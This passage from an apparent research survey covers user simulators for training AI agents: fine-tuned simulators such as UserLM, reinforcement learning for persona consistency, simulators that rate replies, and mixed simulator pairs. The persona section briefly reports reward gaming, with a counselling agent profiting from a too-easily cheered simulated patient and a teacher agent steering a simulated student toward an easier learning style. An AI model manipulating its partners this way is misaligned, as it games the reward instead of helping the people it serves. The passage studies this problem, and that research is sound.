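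Resemblance may also be a poor guide to usefulness, as it was for the simulated motorway drivers in the second section. The index gives writing style as much weight as reactions. UserLM's lowest score was for style, but it scored 80.0 for reactions, ahead of GPT-4o's 72.4. If an agent learns mostly from how customers respond to it, UserLM might be a better training partner than its index suggests. Zhou and colleagues did not train any agents with the simulators. To find out, someone would have to train one agent with UserLM and another with the top-scoring prompted model, then test both with real customers.

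Agents succeeded less often with all four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' failure to follow instructions, whereas the UserLM researchers interpreted a similar drop as a sign of realism. An assistant's success rate can't show which explanation is right, because it would fall with either a confused simulator or a realistically difficult one. The mismatch between tasks probably explains most of UserLM's low index. The obvious remedy is to fine-tune on conversations from the task itself. Zhou and colleagues reserved the conversations from their 451 human participants for testing and recommend collecting a separate set for training.

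### Reinforcement learning for consistent personas

Recordings rarely follow one person for long, and a model prompted to play a persona can drift out of character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few kind words. A counselling agent could easily earn reward from such a patient. In earlier work on teaching, the teacher persuaded a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach.

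They reversed the usual training loop, keeping the agent fixed and training the simulated human with PPO. A judge model J compares each of the simulator's T lines r_t with the persona P, and gives 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not. The average is

consistency = (1/T) Σ_t J(P, r_t)

Two other measures check whether a line contradicts an earlier one, and whether the partner still answers questions about its persona the same way later in the conversation. Only the first measure served as the reward. Compared with the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 58.5 per cent for a casual chat partner, 37.6 per cent for a patient and 20.6 per cent for a student. The judge agreed with human raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other.

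Consistency over a conversation matters for training because it gives simulated people stable differences, which the coin-flipping stag hunter lacked. But the reward penalises every change. A patient who never improves gets a perfect score, and a counsellor who practised with that patient could never learn what helps. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people change their minds and that their method may penalise justified shifts. GPT-4o mini also wrote the patients' personas, so a patient can match its persona closely without resembling a real patient. Abdulhai and colleagues did not train a counsellor or teacher with the improved simulators.

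### Simulators that also rate the assistant

A person may be unhappy with a reply without saying so. In October 2026, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained the simulators mentioned in the previous section, which privately rate each reply. The simulators also write a first-person thought and record whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether the user's reaction is criticism, praise or neither.

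WildChat doesn't record users' thoughts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations. It labelled 14 per cent of reactions as criticism and only 1 per cent as praise, so the warm thanks many prompted simulators give look unrealistic. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on the messages and evaluations together. They scored realism by comparing ten statistics of the simulator's text with those of people's text, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

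| Gemma 3 simulator | Realism, 12B | Realism, 27B | Criticises when people do, 12B (F1) | Criticises when people do, 27B (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.51 | 0.51 | 67.1 | 72.4 |
| Fine-tuned on messages | 0.77 | 0.86 | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| Fine-tuned on messages and evaluations | 0.86 | 0.85 | 73.0 | 69.9 |

Most of the gain in realism comes from fine-tuning on real messages. The evaluations increase realism further at 12 billion parameters but not at 27 billion, and they make the timing of criticism slightly worse at both sizes.

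Fine-tuning improved the simulators' ratings more clearly. Across 909 tutoring and writing conversations, the fine-tuned simulators' ratings correlated with people's own ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. However, when an external judge supplied the reward, adding evaluations to the simulator improved the trained assistant by no more than the variation between test runs. The main practical benefit so far is therefore reduced computation.

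### Combining simulators

If one simulator is too terse and another too talkative, using both may come closer to the mix of real users. Mehri and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. The table gives the divergence from real users (lower is better), with the better single simulator's score in brackets.

| Pair | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
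| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 (0.246) | 0.459 (0.466) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B | 0.251 (0.246) | 0.401 (0.411) |
| Gemma 4 31B and UserLM-8B | 0.270 (0.297) | 0.441 (0.411) |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 (0.297) | 0.572 (0.545) |

The divergence of an equal mixture can't exceed the average of the two separate divergences, so a pair is worth using only if it has a lower divergence than its better member. Some pairs did, but the improvement was small compared with the divergence that remained. Mixing can correct how often a behaviour occurs but can't add one that neither simulator has. Mehri and colleagues did not train an assistant with any of the pairs.

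### Adding a little human play to a game partner

None of the language-model partners for Overcooked described so far learned from recordings of human play. Such recordings are scarce, but even the few from the 2019 study might be enough to adjust a model that can already play the game. In the GAMMA experiments, adding human games to a simulated population improved the collaborator's scores with people.

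One use of such games would be to set the proportions of different partners. Suppose a language model has written K partners as code, and P_k is the probability that partner k would have made all of a player's recorded moves. A designer could choose the weights w, which add up to 1, to maximise

Σ over players of log(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_K P_K)

With four partners, this means estimating only three independent numbers. Each partner would need a small chance of moving at random, because a strict script gives zero probability to a player who departs from it even once. A partner that matched nobody would get a weight near zero. But a small sample can easily miss a rare style. If one person in twenty plays a certain way, a sample of 30 will include nobody who does about a fifth of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

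Researchers could also use records of human games to set the numbers in a partner's code, such as how long it hesitates or how readily it switches jobs. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) uses a simulated cook tuned this way, though it was not made with a language model. An earlier team had fitted the cook's parameters to human data with the cross-entropy method, which tries many random settings, keeps those that best match the data, and draws new settings close to them. The paper uses the cook only to test its collaborators, in five kitchens they had not seen in training.

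*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) uses short written thoughts to steer a model that imitates varied styles of play. In one Cramped Room game, the closest description at all four checks was of a player who grabs onions quickly and puts speed before precision. Such control would help a designer who wants a hurried partner, but the designer would still need recordings of people to learn how hurried players behave and how common they are.

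### Old assistants and missing people

Fine-tuning a simulator takes relatively little computing. Suh and colleagues used 120 processor-hours to fine-tune their 14-billion-parameter simulator, about a fifth of what they used to train a single assistant with it. It is harder to get a large set of conversations from the right task. WildChat has hundreds of thousands of conversations because its users got free access to a chatbot, and few hospitals or households could collect that many.

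The main WildChat data come from April 2023 to May 2024, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Someone who expects a chatbot to make mistakes may check everything, while someone using a 2026 model may hand over a whole project in one message. The data's age did little harm in one test, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did just as well with another simulator built from later conversations. But the users in those later conversations were also talking mostly to OpenAI models, and the later simulator is not a substitute for people using current agents.

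Some people are missing from the training data. Both UserLM and the simulator built by Suh and colleagues learned only from English conversations. Filters also remove conversations whose opening message contains a common template. This keeps a few popular prompts from dominating training, but it also excludes real users who paste in templates. In the later WildChat collection, this step discarded 768,835 of about 1.02 million English conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues note that non-native speakers may phrase requests differently and suggest fine-tuning UserLM further for particular groups, which would take less data than training from scratch.

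UserLM's base model probably had no safety training, so UserLM may be more likely to produce toxic text. Another risk is that detectors have trouble recognising its messages as artificial.

### Keeping up with the collaborator

A simulator that is accurate at the start can become wrong as the collaborator learns, as the second section explained. Suh and colleagues propose retraining the simulator as one answer. Developers would let people use the improved assistant, record the conversations, fine-tune the simulator on them, and then resume training the assistant. Each round would cover the situations that the latest assistant creates, but it would also bring back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid and expose people to an assistant that might have learned something harmful.

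Their other main proposal, introduced in the second section, is to start from part of a real conversation and simulate only a few more turns. Suppose the simulator's probabilities differ from a person's by at most 5 per cent at each turn, and the conversation gets one final score out of 10. Under the error bound from that section, the simulator's errors can change the expected score by up to 2.5 points over five turns, but only 1 point over two. Suh and colleagues used a limited version of this idea by starting with a real first message. They suggest varying the number of simulated turns to balance accuracy against practice in planning ahead, but did not test the full version or retraining.

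The two proposals work better together. Short continuations limit the simulator's errors, but continuations of old recordings start from situations that an older assistant created. A modest number of new conversations with the current assistant would supply better starting points, even before there were enough to retrain the simulator.
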